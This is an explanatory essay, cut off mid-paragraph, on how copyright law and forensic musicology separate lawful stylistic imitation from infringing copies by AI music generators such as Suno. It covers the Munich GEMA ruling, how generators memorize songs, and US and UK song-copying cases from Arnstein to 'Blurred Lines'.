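# Whether courts and forensic musicologists can tell derivative AI music from infringing copies

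## What copyright protects in a song, and how a generator makes one

An AI music generator is a program that turns a written request, or prompt, into a finished recording, often a whole song with vocals. The companies Suno and Udio run two of the best known. In its statement of facts in a lawsuit against Suno, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) reported that Suno had more than 10 million users by May 2024 and offered a subscription of 500 tracks a month for $10. Suno had trained its generator on millions of complete recordings. Some of the tracks it returns, called outputs, resemble songs from that training material, and owners of such songs have sued in Germany and the United States.

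Courts dealt with accusations of musical copying long before AI. They let musicians imitate each other's style but forbid them to copy protected expression, meaning the specific, original creative choices in a work. To tell the two apart, they compare the songs, often with the help of a forensic musicologist, an expert who assesses how significant the similarities are. Whether that comparison still works when a machine made the second song depends partly on what the law protects and partly on how the machine comes to produce a similar song.

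In ordinary speech, "derivative" music is unoriginal music, such as a synth-pop song that sounds like every other synth-pop song of 1984. Making it is legal. The *Copyright Law of the United States* defines a "derivative work" more narrowly, as a work "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation or musical arrangement. The owner of the original controls the making of such works, so an arrangement infringes if the arranger had neither permission nor a legal exception. Under section 103 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the new work also gets no copyright in any part that uses existing material unlawfully. The congressional report on that section gives the example of an unauthorized translation of a novel, which the translator could not copyright at all. A lawful song that is merely unoriginal can sound much like an infringing derivative work.

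### Two copyrights in one track

A commercial track normally carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, which is the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics as written. The other covers the sound recording, which is one fixed performance of that song. The composition's authors are usually the composer and lyricist, while the recording's are the performer, the producer or both, and a record label usually ends up owning the recording. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, copyright in the recording is no substitute for copyright in the composition. The office's *Copyright Registration for Sound Recordings* gives the example of "Rolling in the Deep". Adele and Paul Epworth wrote the song, and Aretha Franklin's recording of it is a separate work. Once a song has been recorded, other musicians may record it too, but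 the office's *Circular 50* notes that they must pay the composition's owner.

Federal copyright covered compositions long before it covered recordings, as the federal appeals court for the western states recounted in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). Congress first listed musical compositions in the copyright statute in 1831, when lawyers understood a composition to be printed music. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of a song, because a roll is not notation that a person can read. Congress overrode that ruling a year later. Recordings did not receive federal protection until 1972.

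The owner of "Taurus", the song at issue in *Skidmore*, registered it as an unpublished work in 1967, when registration required a deposit of sheet music. The appeals court held that the copyright covered only what was on that single page, not what the band added in performance. So a listener who compares an old record with a new AI song may hear similarities that the composition copyright never covered.

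A generator synthesizes new audio, so it can repeat a composition without reusing any of the original recording, just as a cover band can. It therefore matters whether the plaintiff is suing over the composition or the recording. The plaintiff in Munich was GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, and its case concerned compositions. Record labels own recordings, and American law treats imitating a recording very differently from duplicating it.

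### Ideas, expression and proof of copying

Neither copyright covers everything in the work. Copyright protects only the parts that are original to the author. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), in which a publisher of regional telephone directories had copied listings from a small Kansas phone company. Of the 46,878 listings in the publisher's directory, 1,309 were identical to the phone company's, including four fictitious entries that the phone company had planted to catch copyists. The publisher still won, because listing names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order involves no creative choice. The Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low", but a white-pages directory did not meet it.

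Justice O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, tied this to the principle that copyright in any work protects the author's expression but leaves its ideas and facts free for anyone to use. In music, anyone can use a disco beat or the idea of a sad song in a major key, but a distinctive melody with its own rhythm and words is protected expression. Most disputes are about material between these two.

*Feist* also shows why courts break an infringement claim into parts, since the publisher had plainly copied but had not infringed. In *Skidmore*, a suit over whether "Stairway to Heaven" took from "Taurus", the appeals court listed what a plaintiff must prove. The plaintiff must own a valid copyright. The defendant must have copied the work in fact, which means drawing on it rather than arriving at the same result independently. The defendant must also have taken enough protected expression to make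 the two works substantially similar. The court assesses that similarity first through expert analysis and then through an ordinary listener's impression. The judges complained that lawyers too often use "substantial similarity" to mean both copying and taking protected expression.

The shorthand is misleading because the two elements call for different evidence. Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the earlier song and that the songs share features unlikely to come from chance or a common source. Even unprotected features can help prove copying, as the four fake phone listings did despite having no value as creative expression. But the court disregards unprotected features when it assesses what the defendant took. A musicologist can therefore be right that a shared detail proves copying without having shown infringement.

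Independent creation is a complete defense to copyright infringement. *Feist* gives the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, write identical poems. Both poems are original, and each poet can have a copyright. By the same rule, a songwriter who writes the same tune as an earlier song without ever having heard it does not infringe its copyright.

This defense is an awkward fit for a music generator. A human defendant can swear never to have heard the song, but Suno could not say that about the six songs in the Munich case, because all six were in its training data. Access is therefore easy to prove, but it is weak evidence of copying. A system trained on millions of songs has had access to nearly everything, including whatever the songs of a genre have in common, and it might produce a familiar-sounding chorus from those shared features alone. Suno made a similar argument in Munich,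 attributing any similarities to statistically learned patterns and to prompts that narrowed the range of possible results. Whether that is plausible depends on how the model generates music.

### From recordings to a new song

Commercial developers disclose little about their systems, but in the factual part of its judgment, Munich Regional Court I described how Suno extracted recordings from YouTube. The company got around a "rolling cipher", a protection that hides the address where each file is stored. It then paired every recording with its metadata, such as title, genre and lyrics. As a result, when a user types a title, genre or lyrics, those words call up the patterns that training has linked to them.

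Software next turns the sound into numbers that a model can handle. It cuts the audio into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and describes each one with tokens, small numerical units that record properties such as volume, timbre and whether someone is singing. This deliberately discards fine detail. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) works through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open generator from 2023. MusicGen's audio has 32,000 measurements per second, which the software groups into 50 frames of 640, each lasting 20 milliseconds. Four tokens describe each frame. The first gives a rough approximation, and each of the others corrects part of the remaining error. Each token comes from a table of 2,048 entries and therefore carries 11 bits, so one second of music takes 200 tokens, or 2,200 bits. If the original used 16 bits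 per measurement, that is a reduction of more than two hundredfold.

Training then fits a model to these sequences. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and adjusts them over many rounds and billions of calculations. For a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots, the task is to predict the next token from the earlier ones. In simplified form, training minimizes

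L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens, description),

where the sum runs over the training music. L falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. Learning how disco bass lines usually move will lower it. So will learning one particular disco song by heart, and nothing in the formula prefers the first kind of learning to the second.

To make a new song, the transformer takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a score for every possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by giving a token with score a the probability e^a divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens. Identical inputs always give identical probabilities. The software then either takes the most likely token every time or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random drawing is one reason the same prompt can yield different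 songs, since an early choice changes the context for everything after it. Suno returns two recordings for each prompt.

Suno told the court that its selection mechanism aims for creative variation, not replication. Drawing tokens at random does generally produce variation, but it gives little protection against copying when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Suppose a model assigned a probability of 0.9 to each successive token of a song from its training set. The chance of reproducing one second of the song exactly, which takes 200 tokens in MusicGen, would be 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. At 0.999 per token, the chance would be about 82 percent. A composer also does not need to prove an exact match. People recognize a tune in another key or another singer's voice, even though such a recording may share few acoustic tokens with the original.

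Suno's system also contains a diffusion model, which works by removing noise. During training, the software mixes random noise into real music, and the model learns to estimate the added noise. In the notation of Modrzejewski and colleagues, the noisy version is h_t = α_t·h_0 + σ_t·ε, where h_0 is the clean music in compressed form, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions. Training reduces the squared difference between ε and the model's estimate of it. To generate music, the system starts with pure noise, estimates the noise component, subtracts part of it, and repeats until music remains. Each step can be deterministic, but different starting noise leads to a different result, so the starting noise is a second source of variety.

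Many recent systems combine the two methods. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a language model first plans a coarse version of the piece and a diffusion model then renders it as sound. The plan often consists of "semantic" tokens, which keep pitch, lyrics and timing but discard timbre and room acoustics. The two stages roughly match the legal distinction between a composition and a recording, since the plan settles most of the composition and the renderer adds most of what belongs to the recording. Such a system could in principle repeat a memorized melody in a voice and an arrangement that nobody has recorded.

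### Training, model and output

"Did the AI copy the song?" can mean that the company copied it during training, that the finished model contains a copy, or that a particular output is a copy. The Munich court considered each question separately and ruled for GEMA on all three. The judgment was not yet final when Reed Smith published *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

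The facts about training are the least contested. Suno copied complete recordings and defended the copying as fair use, the American exception that weighs the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Whether that defence succeeds does not determine whether a given output contains somebody's chorus. A federal judge made much the same point about text in *Kadrey et al v Meta*, a 2023 order in a suit by authors over Meta's LLaMA language models. The authors claimed that every output was an infringing derivative work because the models had trained on their books. Judge Chhabria disagreed, writing that they would have to show that the outputs "incorporate in some form a portion of" the books (quoted in *Facebook’s LLaMa Defeats Copyright Claims*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2023). As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted, the authors still had to allege similarity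 even though whole books were duplicated in training.

Whether the model contains the songs is much harder to settle. In the same American order, the court called it "nonsensical" to describe the LLaMA models themselves as derivative works, since a model does not recast or adapt a book. But that ruling concerned adaptation, whereas GEMA claimed that Suno's model held reproductions through memorization, meaning that the parameters retained enough of a training song for the model to bring it back in whole or in part. Memorized material turning up in an output is called regurgitation. Both sides accepted that the model contains no audio files. Suno maintained that the parameters hold only general patterns and have too little room for even 1 percent of the training data. The second claim may well be correct, but it doesn't rule out memorization of particular songs. A fraction of 1 percent of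 millions of recordings can still be thousands of songs, and a melody takes far less space than a recording. Suno also asked why a model that stored only a small selection would happen to have stored these six. They were well-known hits, though, so they are hardly a random sample.

Listeners, courts and musicologists have to draw the line between imitation and infringement by comparing the output with the original. The state of the model matters as evidence, because if it has memorized a song, independent creation becomes a poor explanation for an output that resembles that song. But this argument can become circular. GEMA inferred memorization from the resemblance between outputs and originals, reasoning that chance could not account for it and that the lyrics in its prompts fixed little more than the stress of the syllables. Suno replied that lyrics largely dictate rhythm and melodic contour,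 so a similar tune might follow from the words. If resemblance is the only proof of memorization, then memorization cannot strengthen the case that the resemblance came from copying. That requires separate evidence, either from inside the model or from experiments that vary the prompt and the training data.

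## How courts have judged similarity between human songs

American courts still infer copying from the resemblance between songs using a framework from 1946, when a federal appeals court ruled on a songwriter's suit against Cole Porter.

### *Arnstein v. Porter* and the lay listener

Ira Arnstein believed that successful songwriters were profiting from his work. *Arnstein v. Porter* was the last of his five lawsuits against songwriters, publishers and licensing organizations, according to Charles Cronin's notes on the case for George Washington University's online collection of music copyright disputes. Arnstein claimed that Cole Porter hits including "Night and Day" and "Don't Fence Me In" copied from his songs. The trial judge called his story "fantastic" and ruled for Porter without a trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed most of that ruling and sent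 the case to a jury.

Judge Jerome Frank's majority opinion set out the two-part test that courts still use, which asks whether the defendant copied the song and whether the defendant took too much, which he called "improper appropriation". He treated both as questions of fact. If the songs have nothing in common, no amount of access can prove copying. If there is some evidence of access, the jury decides whether the similarities are strong enough to infer copying. If there is none, the similarities must be so striking that they exclude independent creation. Musicologists may testify about whether copying occurred and analyze the songs note by note, which lawyers call dissection.

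Frank barred dissection from the question of improper appropriation. He reasoned that a composer's legal interest is in the money earned from the public's enjoyment of the music, so the jury should decide whether the defendant took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he wrongfully appropriated something of the plaintiff's. Musicians may help the jury predict how ordinary people would react, but the impression the music makes on their own "refined ears" is irrelevant. Frank added in a footnote that a court could properly keep tone-deaf people off the jury.

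In Arnstein v. Porter, the judges listened to phonograph recordings that Porter's side had submitted. The majority heard similarities too weak to prove copying alone, but sufficient for a jury if Arnstein could show that Porter had access to his songs, one of which had sold more than a million copies. Judge Clark, dissenting, played the records repeatedly and could not hear the similarities. The only specific one mentioned to him was a repeated E, which he thought too ordinary to matter. He complained that the "tinny tintinnabulations" of the records had distracted the court from the written music.

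Cronin found only a few short motifs in common between the songs. The refrain of Arnstein's "I Love You Madly" and Porter's "Night and Day" both open with a repeated note, then fall a whole step and two half steps before rising a half step. The first four notes of Arnstein's "Modern Messiah" match notes sung to the words "starry skies above" in "Don't Fence Me In". The jury eventually found for Porter.

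Cronin reads Clark's dissent as arguing that Frank assigned the experts to the wrong question. Ordinary listeners can tell that two songs sound alike, but they can't know which shared features were already common property. A jury that hears the same disco beat under two melodies may find the songs similar because of a beat that nobody owns. Frank's best answer is that the harm is commercial, since songs compete for listeners regardless of how a musicologist analyzes the score. Both points are sound, and courts have tried to accommodate both in the decades since.

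Later courts also dropped Frank's rule that a case must go to trial if there is "the slightest doubt" about the facts. A judge can now grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when there is no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. This gave judges much more control over music cases.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic similarity

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, adapted *Arnstein* in *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), a dispute over costumed characters in hamburger advertising. The court split substantial similarity into an "extrinsic" and an "intrinsic" test, and a plaintiff has to pass both. In *Krofft*, the extrinsic test covered similarity of ideas and the intrinsic test covered similarity of expression. Later decisions applied both tests to expression.

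IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) describes the current extrinsic test as an objective one that a judge may decide with the help of experts. For songs, a musicologist separates common material from original material at this stage, then compares the original material. The jury applies the intrinsic test, judging as ordinary observers whether the works share a "total concept and feel". Under *Krofft*, experts can therefore help determine what is protected, a role *Arnstein* had denied them. But jurors are not required to disregard the unprotected material when they consider the overall feel.

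The arrangement also favors defendants on appeal. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains that a defendant who loses can often get an appeals court to review the extrinsic comparison, but a plaintiff who loses because the jury found no intrinsic similarity has almost nothing to appeal, since the jury doesn't have to explain its impression.

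That complaint has reached the Ninth Circuit in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, in which a photographer sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D for inking his portrait of Miles Davis on a client's arm. A jury found no substantial similarity, and three appeals judges upheld the verdict in January 2026. Two of them wrote that precedent had forced them to. One of the two, Judge Johnstone, said that "a test that produces such a result cannot be right", as quoted by the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. In June the Ninth Circuit vacated that ruling and agreed to rehear the case en banc (before a larger panel), according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. At the argument in late September, the photographer's lawyer urged the judges to abolish the intrinsic test, Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported. No decision had been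 reported by early December. If the judges abolish the test, expert analysis will carry more weight in music cases in the western states.

### Copying without knowing it

George Harrison lost the best-known American case about unconscious copying of a song. The owner of "He's So Fine", which Ronald Mack wrote and the Chiffons recorded in 1962, sued over Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, District Judge Owen (1976) wrote out both melodies in do-re-mi syllables.

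"He's So Fine" repeats a short phrase, sol-mi-re, four times, then another, sol-la-do-la-do, four times. One repetition of the second phrase adds a grace note, a quick ornamental "re", to make sol-la-do-la-re-do. "My Sweet Lord" also has the first phrase four times, but it has the second phrase three times, followed by a transitional passage about as long as the missing repetition. The grace note comes in the same place, and the harmonies are identical.

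Neither phrase was new. But all the experts agreed that repeating one four times and then the other four times was highly unusual, and Harrison's own expert, Harold Barlow, admitted he had never come across this pattern elsewhere. Other defense witnesses pointed to differences between the songs. Owen attributed these differences to the lyrics, since words with more or fewer syllables require small changes to a tune.

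The match was probably so damaging because it was unlikely to be a coincidence. Together, the two phrases have eight notes and use only five notes of the scale (do, re, mi, sol and la), so a rough count gives 5^8, or 390,625, possible sequences. Songwriters prefer some sequences to others, which makes a coincidence much more likely than one in 390,625. But the count leaves out the pattern of repetitions and the grace note, which make it less likely.

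Owen questioned Harrison at length about how he had written the song. Harrison remembered playing two chords backstage in Copenhagen while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them. The melody took shape later, in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston, and Harrison could not say which of them had come up with the grace note. Owen believed the copying was not deliberate. He concluded that Harrison had liked the combination because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember. That song, "He's So Fine", had spent five weeks at number one in the United States and had also been a hit in England. Owen wrote that subconscious copying is still infringement under the law.

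Owen had no direct evidence about Harrison's subconscious. He inferred the copying from the close match between the songs and Harrison's obvious exposure to the earlier one, which would have been equally good evidence of deliberate theft. He did not need to decide with any certainty whether the copying was deliberate, because intent made no difference to liability. By the same reasoning, it would be a weak defense to say that nobody meant a music generator to repeat a tune.

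Unconscious copying also requires exposure to the earlier work. In a 1982 Canadian case summarized by GW Law, the judge found a "remarkable similarity" between the plaintiff's melody and two other composers' pieces, which allegedly contained 16 and eight bars of it. He still rejected the claim of unconscious copying because nothing connected the defendants with the plaintiff or his music.

In *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), an English court reached a similar result over a much shorter passage. Ed Sheeran and his co-writers asked the High Court to declare that "Shape of You" did not infringe "Oh Why", a 2015 song by Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue. The dispute was about the songs' hooks, a repeated "Oh I" in Sheeran's and a repeated "Oh why" in Chokri's. Both climb the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale very common in blues and pop. Mr Justice Zacaroli found that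 Sheeran had copied neither deliberately nor subconsciously. He considered the evidence that Sheeran had heard "Oh Why" speculative, and thought the phrase so short and obvious in its context that Sheeran had no need to look for it in someone else's song.

Harrison's loss and Sheeran's win are easy to reconcile. Harrison had certainly heard the earlier song, which was famous, and he reproduced a long pattern from it, including an ornament. Sheeran's case involved four consecutive notes of a common scale, which are weak evidence of copying even against someone who knew the earlier song.

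### "Stairway to Heaven" and the inverse ratio rule

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, access was proven, but the material the two songs shared was old. "Taurus" and "Stairway to Heaven" both open in A minor, with broken chords over a line that descends by half steps from A through G sharp, G and F sharp to F. Composers have used this pattern, called a descending chromatic line, for centuries. The jury had to judge the similarity from the single page of sheet music that the "Taurus" copyright covered.

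The jurors' verdict is unusually informative because they answered a series of specific questions. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *R.I.P. Inverse Ratio Rule* (2020), they found that the plaintiff owned the copyright and that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus", but that the songs were not substantially similar. Three appeals judges ordered a new trial, but a larger panel of the same court reinstated the verdict in March 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

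Part of the appeal concerned the trial judge's instruction to the jury that copyright does not protect common musical elements on their own, including short three-note sequences. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case*, the larger panel found no reversible error in this instruction because the judge had also said that an original work could incorporate such elements.

The panel also abolished the inverse ratio rule, which the Ninth Circuit had used since *Krofft*. Under this rule, a plaintiff who proved a high degree of access needed to show less similarity. The judges wrote that the rule "defies logic", a phrase quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020). If more access always reduced the similarity required, a plaintiff who proved complete access should be able to win even if the two songs had nothing in common. The rule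 also favored the owners of the most popular works. The judges observed, too, that access had come to mean very little now that anyone can stream almost any song on demand. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected the rule, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020) noted.

Access still counts as evidence of copying, but it no longer makes up for too little protected expression in the copied material. The change matters for AI music generators because the old rule would have lowered the threshold for infringement for every song in their training sets.

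Judges and juries may not keep access and similarity apart in practice. Cronin noted that in a 1952 New York case about the ballads "Tonight He Sailed Again" and "I Love You, Yes I Do", people involved with the two songs knew each other socially and professionally. He suspected that these connections had influenced the finding of infringement more than the court admitted. Appeals courts can abolish a rule linking access to similarity more easily than they can stop people from hearing more similarity once they know that the defendant had the record.

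### When a combination of common elements belongs to someone

Under the principle of selection and arrangement, a composer can own an original combination of elements that are individually free for anyone to use. Without this principle, excluding common elements from copyright would leave every song unprotected, since all songs use the same notes. *Feist*, the telephone-directory case, states the principle for collections of facts, and courts apply it to music.

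Courts are cautious about protecting a combination of unprotected musical elements. The Ninth Circuit usually applies a formula from *Satava v. Lowry*, a 2003 case about glass jellyfish sculptures. The elements must be "numerous enough", and their selection and arrangement "original enough", for the combination to count as a work of authorship. In *Skidmore*, the court added that listing several features two songs share is not enough. The plaintiff has to explain how the composer combined them into a particular pattern. Otherwise a musicologist could list many matches between any two songs in the same genre (minor key, steady eighth notes, broken chords, falling bass) and call the list a combination.

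The plaintiff in *Skidmore* never got a ruling on whether "Taurus" contained such a pattern. The majority held that he had not presented the theory at trial, so he could not complain that the judge left it out of the jury instructions. Judge Watford agreed with the outcome but saw no reason to decide that point, and two other judges dissented over it. The majority did not reject the theory itself, and the law firm Lowe Law found encouragement in a footnote where the majority said it was not requiring extra similarity for claims of this kind.

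*Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* raised the question of how small a combination of musical elements can be and still be protected by copyright. Structured Asset Sales, which buys shares of song royalties and turns them into securities for investors, owned a one-ninth interest in the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" (1973). It sued Ed Sheeran over "Thinking Out Loud" (2014). Its case rested on a four-chord progression and the timing of the chord changes (harmonic rhythm), in which some chords arrive slightly ahead of the beat (syncopation).

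Gaye's progression is I–iii–IV–V, where each numeral gives the chord's place in the scale. Sheeran mostly replaced the iii with another form of the I chord. These two chords have the same bass note and share two of their three notes, so the progressions sound very similar but are not identical.

The Second Circuit ruled for Sheeran in November 2024. According to Justia's summary, the court found the progression ubiquitous in pop music and held that adding a common syncopation did not make it original. Well-known songs had used the same combination before 1973. As in *Skidmore*, only the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office counted, so the court excluded a bass line that is in Gaye's recording but not in the sheet music. The company argued that any musician would infer the bass line from the written chords. The judges replied that if it was that obvious, it added nothing original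 to them. They also compared the songs as wholes and found no substantial similarity.

The ruling reflects a concern that a monopoly on simple combinations would stop other people from writing songs. The small number of such combinations supports this concern. A major key has seven basic chords, so a progression that starts on the home chord and uses four different chords has 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possibilities. Each of the three later chords can arrive on the beat or just before it, which gives eight timing patterns and 960 combinations in all. A few hundred copyright owners could claim all of them. Far more melodies are possible, since twelve notes drawn from a seven-note scale allow 7^12 sequences, or nearly 14 billion. Even so, Judge Learned Hand, in an earlier Arnstein case, thought so few of these were agreeable that nobody should be amazed when a twelve-note theme appeared twice.

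In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. The refusal set no precedent, but it left the Second Circuit's ruling in force in New York, where much of the music industry litigates.

Sheeran had already won a jury trial over the same two songs in *Griffin v. Sheeran*, brought by the heirs of Gaye's co-writer Ed Townsend. According to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, the trial court waited for *Skidmore* to be decided, then limited the heirs to the sheet music. In May 2023 the jurors found that Sheeran had created his song independently. Because independent creation is a complete defense, they did not need to decide how similar the songs were or whether anyone could own the chords. The Second Circuit's ruling settles whether anyone could own them, and would protect even a songwriter who knowingly copied them.

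The Sheeran decision soon influenced the lawsuit over Dua Lipa's "Levitating". L. Russell Brown and Sandy Linzer claimed that the song took its main melody from their "Wiggle and Giggle All Night" (1979) and from "Don Diablo" (1980), which they also controlled. In March 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla granted summary judgment to Lipa. FBC News' *Dua Lipa beats lawsuit claiming she copied 'Levitating'* (2025) reports that she held the melody unprotectable in light of the Sheeran decision, though she accepted that some listeners could hear similarities. The shared material consisted of groups of repeated sixteenth notes moving down a scale, and Staveley (2025), in *Dua Lipa wins copyright case over song Levitating*, reports that she found the same elements in Mozart and in Gilbert and Sullivan. She also rejected any claim to "pop with a disco feel" because it is a style.

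One of her distinctions is weaker than it looks. According to the ruling, as quoted in MusicRadar's *Dua Lipa wins victory in Levitating court case*, the notes descend a B minor scale in "Levitating" and a D major scale in "Don Diablo", but those scales contain the same seven notes. They differ mostly in the harmony underneath, so a listener who hums only the tune may notice no difference. A better reason for the decision is that running down a scale on repeated notes is a very old device.

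Complete Music Update's *Dua Lipa triumphs in ‘Levitating’ song-theft lawsuit* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyer promised to appeal and complained of a "growing disconnect" between how courts assess these claims and how people experience music. He has a point about the direction of the law. Frank would probably have let a jury listen to the songs. Failla, in the same circuit, first set aside the elements nobody could own and found too little left for a jury to consider. Her approach fits the limits of copyright better, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how a judge describes the music. A passage described only as "a descending scale" is free for anyone to use, but the same passage would be harder to find in Mozart if the description included its exact rhythm, length, phrasing and position in the song.

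The Ninth Circuit was similarly strict outside music when it rejected a claim against the makers of a *Top Gun* film in *Yonay v. Paramount* in January 2026. Hong's *Top Gun and all that jazz* presents the case as an example of the limits on selection-and-arrangement theories. But plaintiffs do not always lose early. The Ninth Circuit revived a suit against Sam Smith and Normani over their 2019 song "Dancing With a Stranger", and in September 2026 the trial judge said he was unlikely to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Sam Smith Struggles To End 'Dancing With A Stranger' IP Suit*.

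### How predictable the results are

Plaintiffs tend to win when a long stretch of distinctive melody matches, as in the case against Harrison, and to lose when the match consists of chords, scales or a few notes. Between those extremes, there is no fixed amount of music that a songwriter may safely take. Clark's dissent in *Arnstein* collected some of the Second Circuit's earlier results. Six similar bars did not infringe in one case, and neither did a frequently repeated sequence of eight notes in another. Eight bars did infringe in *Wilkie v. Santly Bros.*, where the similarities covered more than three quarters of the significant parts of the song. The plaintiff won without any proof of access.

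Judges can also reach different conclusions about the same songs. In *Structured Asset Sales*, the trial judge first refused to rule for Sheeran without a trial, then reconsidered and granted the ruling, as Loeb & Loeb's *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran et al* (2023) reports. He had changed his view of how many common elements make a combination "numerous". In a passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan, he wrote that "common sense" required more than a commonplace chord progression and harmonic rhythm. In *Skidmore*, three appeals judges overturned the jury's verdict, and a larger panel then reinstated it.

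Comparing cases raises further doubts about how courts judge similarity. Lowe Law argues that "Stairway to Heaven" was much closer to "Taurus" than "Blurred Lines" was to the Marvin Gaye song in *Williams v. Gaye*, yet Gaye's family won and the owner of "Taurus" lost. In *Gray v. Hudson*, a jury found against Katy Perry over an eight-note figure, but the courts threw the verdict out. Results like these give songwriters little guidance in close cases.

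Reported decisions are also a poor sample of musical disputes, because most disputes settle. A simple model shows which ones do not. Let J be the amount at stake, p the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, d the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and C the two sides' combined cost of a trial. The plaintiff will accept anything above pJ minus its own costs, and the defendant will pay anything up to dJ plus its own. They have room for a deal unless

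(p − d) × J > C.

If $2 million is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $1 million combined, a trial makes sense only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 50 percentage points. When both sides expect the plaintiff to win, they settle, and no court writes an opinion. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that litigated cases therefore tend to be those with the most uncertain outcomes. If they are right, published music rulings make the law look more inconsistent than it is, and the win rate in court is weak evidence of how often songwriters copy.

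The model leaves out reputation and precedent, which both matter in music. A star may settle a weak claim to avoid an embarrassing trial, or fight one that would be cheap to settle to discourage others. Sheeran has done some of each. In 2017 he settled a claim that his song "Photograph" matched 39 notes of "Amazing", a song that Matt Cardle had recorded. The claim alleged far more detailed melodic copying than the one about four notes in "Shape of You". No court ruled on it, so the law reports include his victories over chords and a scale but not the dispute with the most extensive alleged copying.

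Even when a case ends in a ruling, researchers may have little access to the file or the songs. Cronin mentions a case against Michael Jackson that rested on resemblances as faint as those in *Arnstein* and that the Ninth Circuit decided fifty years later. The court sealed the file, and he could not get copies of the plaintiff's songs from the lawyers.

Court cases are also a skewed sample because few people sue over a song that earned nothing. "Levitating" alone attracted three lawsuits, according to The Express Tribune's *Dua Lipa wins second copyright lawsuit over Levitating* (2025). Typically the later song is a hit and the earlier one is less famous, so the parties dispute whether the star ever heard the earlier one. The situation is usually reversed when an AI-generated track echoes a hit. The original is famous, the developer's access to it is beyond dispute, and the new track may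 have had very few listeners.

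## Where style ends and protected expression begins

If a developer plainly had access to a song, the dispute is over what the output took from it, and taking a style is lawful. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen explained why in her dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharrell Williams v. Frankie Gaye* (2018), the appeal over the hit "Blurred Lines". A genre is an idea, and its familiar devices are not original, so copyright protects neither. The doctrine of scènes à faire also excludes expression that is standard for its subject, such as a shoot-out in a western. And if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, the idea and its expression "merge", and anyone may use both.

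Grooves and stock chord progressions usually fail on at least one of these grounds. Nguyen quoted a 1952 decision in which a judge called originality of rhythm "a rarity, if not an impossibility". He also quoted a 1964 decision in which the judges doubted that even Irving Berlin should own iambic pentameter. Nobody can write a twelve-bar blues without its chords, so a copyright on those chords would give one owner control of the whole form.

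The rule is harder to apply to music than to stories. The idea of a novel can be put in other words (two young people from feuding families fall in love), and the rest is expression. Paraphrase doesn't separate the two in music. The same passage can be described as "a walking bass", as "a walking bass that climbs the A minor scale", or by writing out every note and rhythm, and nothing in the passage marks where idea becomes expression. Writing about plays in 1930, Learned Hand said that nobody had ever managed to fix this boundary and nobody ever could.

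Even a beat that now belongs to a whole genre was once a particular drummer's or producer's choice. A style also consists of many features, and the law sometimes protects an original selection and arrangement of common features. A long enough list of stylistic similarities can therefore start to look like a protected combination, which is what the judges in the "Blurred Lines" case disagreed about.

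### "Blurred Lines"

Marvin Gaye recorded "Got To Give It Up" in 1976, and it reached number one the next year. Pharrell Williams and Robin Thicke wrote "Blurred Lines" in June 2012, and it became the world's best-selling single of 2013. Gaye's family accused them of infringement. When negotiations failed, Williams and Thicke sued first, seeking a declaration that they had not infringed. Both testified that Gaye had inspired them and that they had access to his song, so the trial was mostly about how much they had taken.

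The trial judge limited the copyright to the sheet music deposited in 1977. An unidentified transcriber had written its six pages after the recording session, since Gaye did not read music fluently. The jury therefore heard edited clips instead of Gaye's record. The clips included only what the experts said was on the pages, which left out the cowbell and the party noises.

Judith Finell, a musicologist for the family, described a "constellation" of eight similarities: a "signature phrase", the hooks, the hooks with backup vocals, a four-note backing part she called "Theme X", the backup hooks, the bass melodies, the keyboard parts and some unusual percussion. She testified that nearly every bar of "Blurred Lines" contained something similar to Gaye's song. Sandy Wilbur, the musicologist for Williams and Thicke, disputed every item. During four hours of cross-examination, Finell admitted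 that the notes of "Theme X" are not in the sheet music, though she considered them implied.

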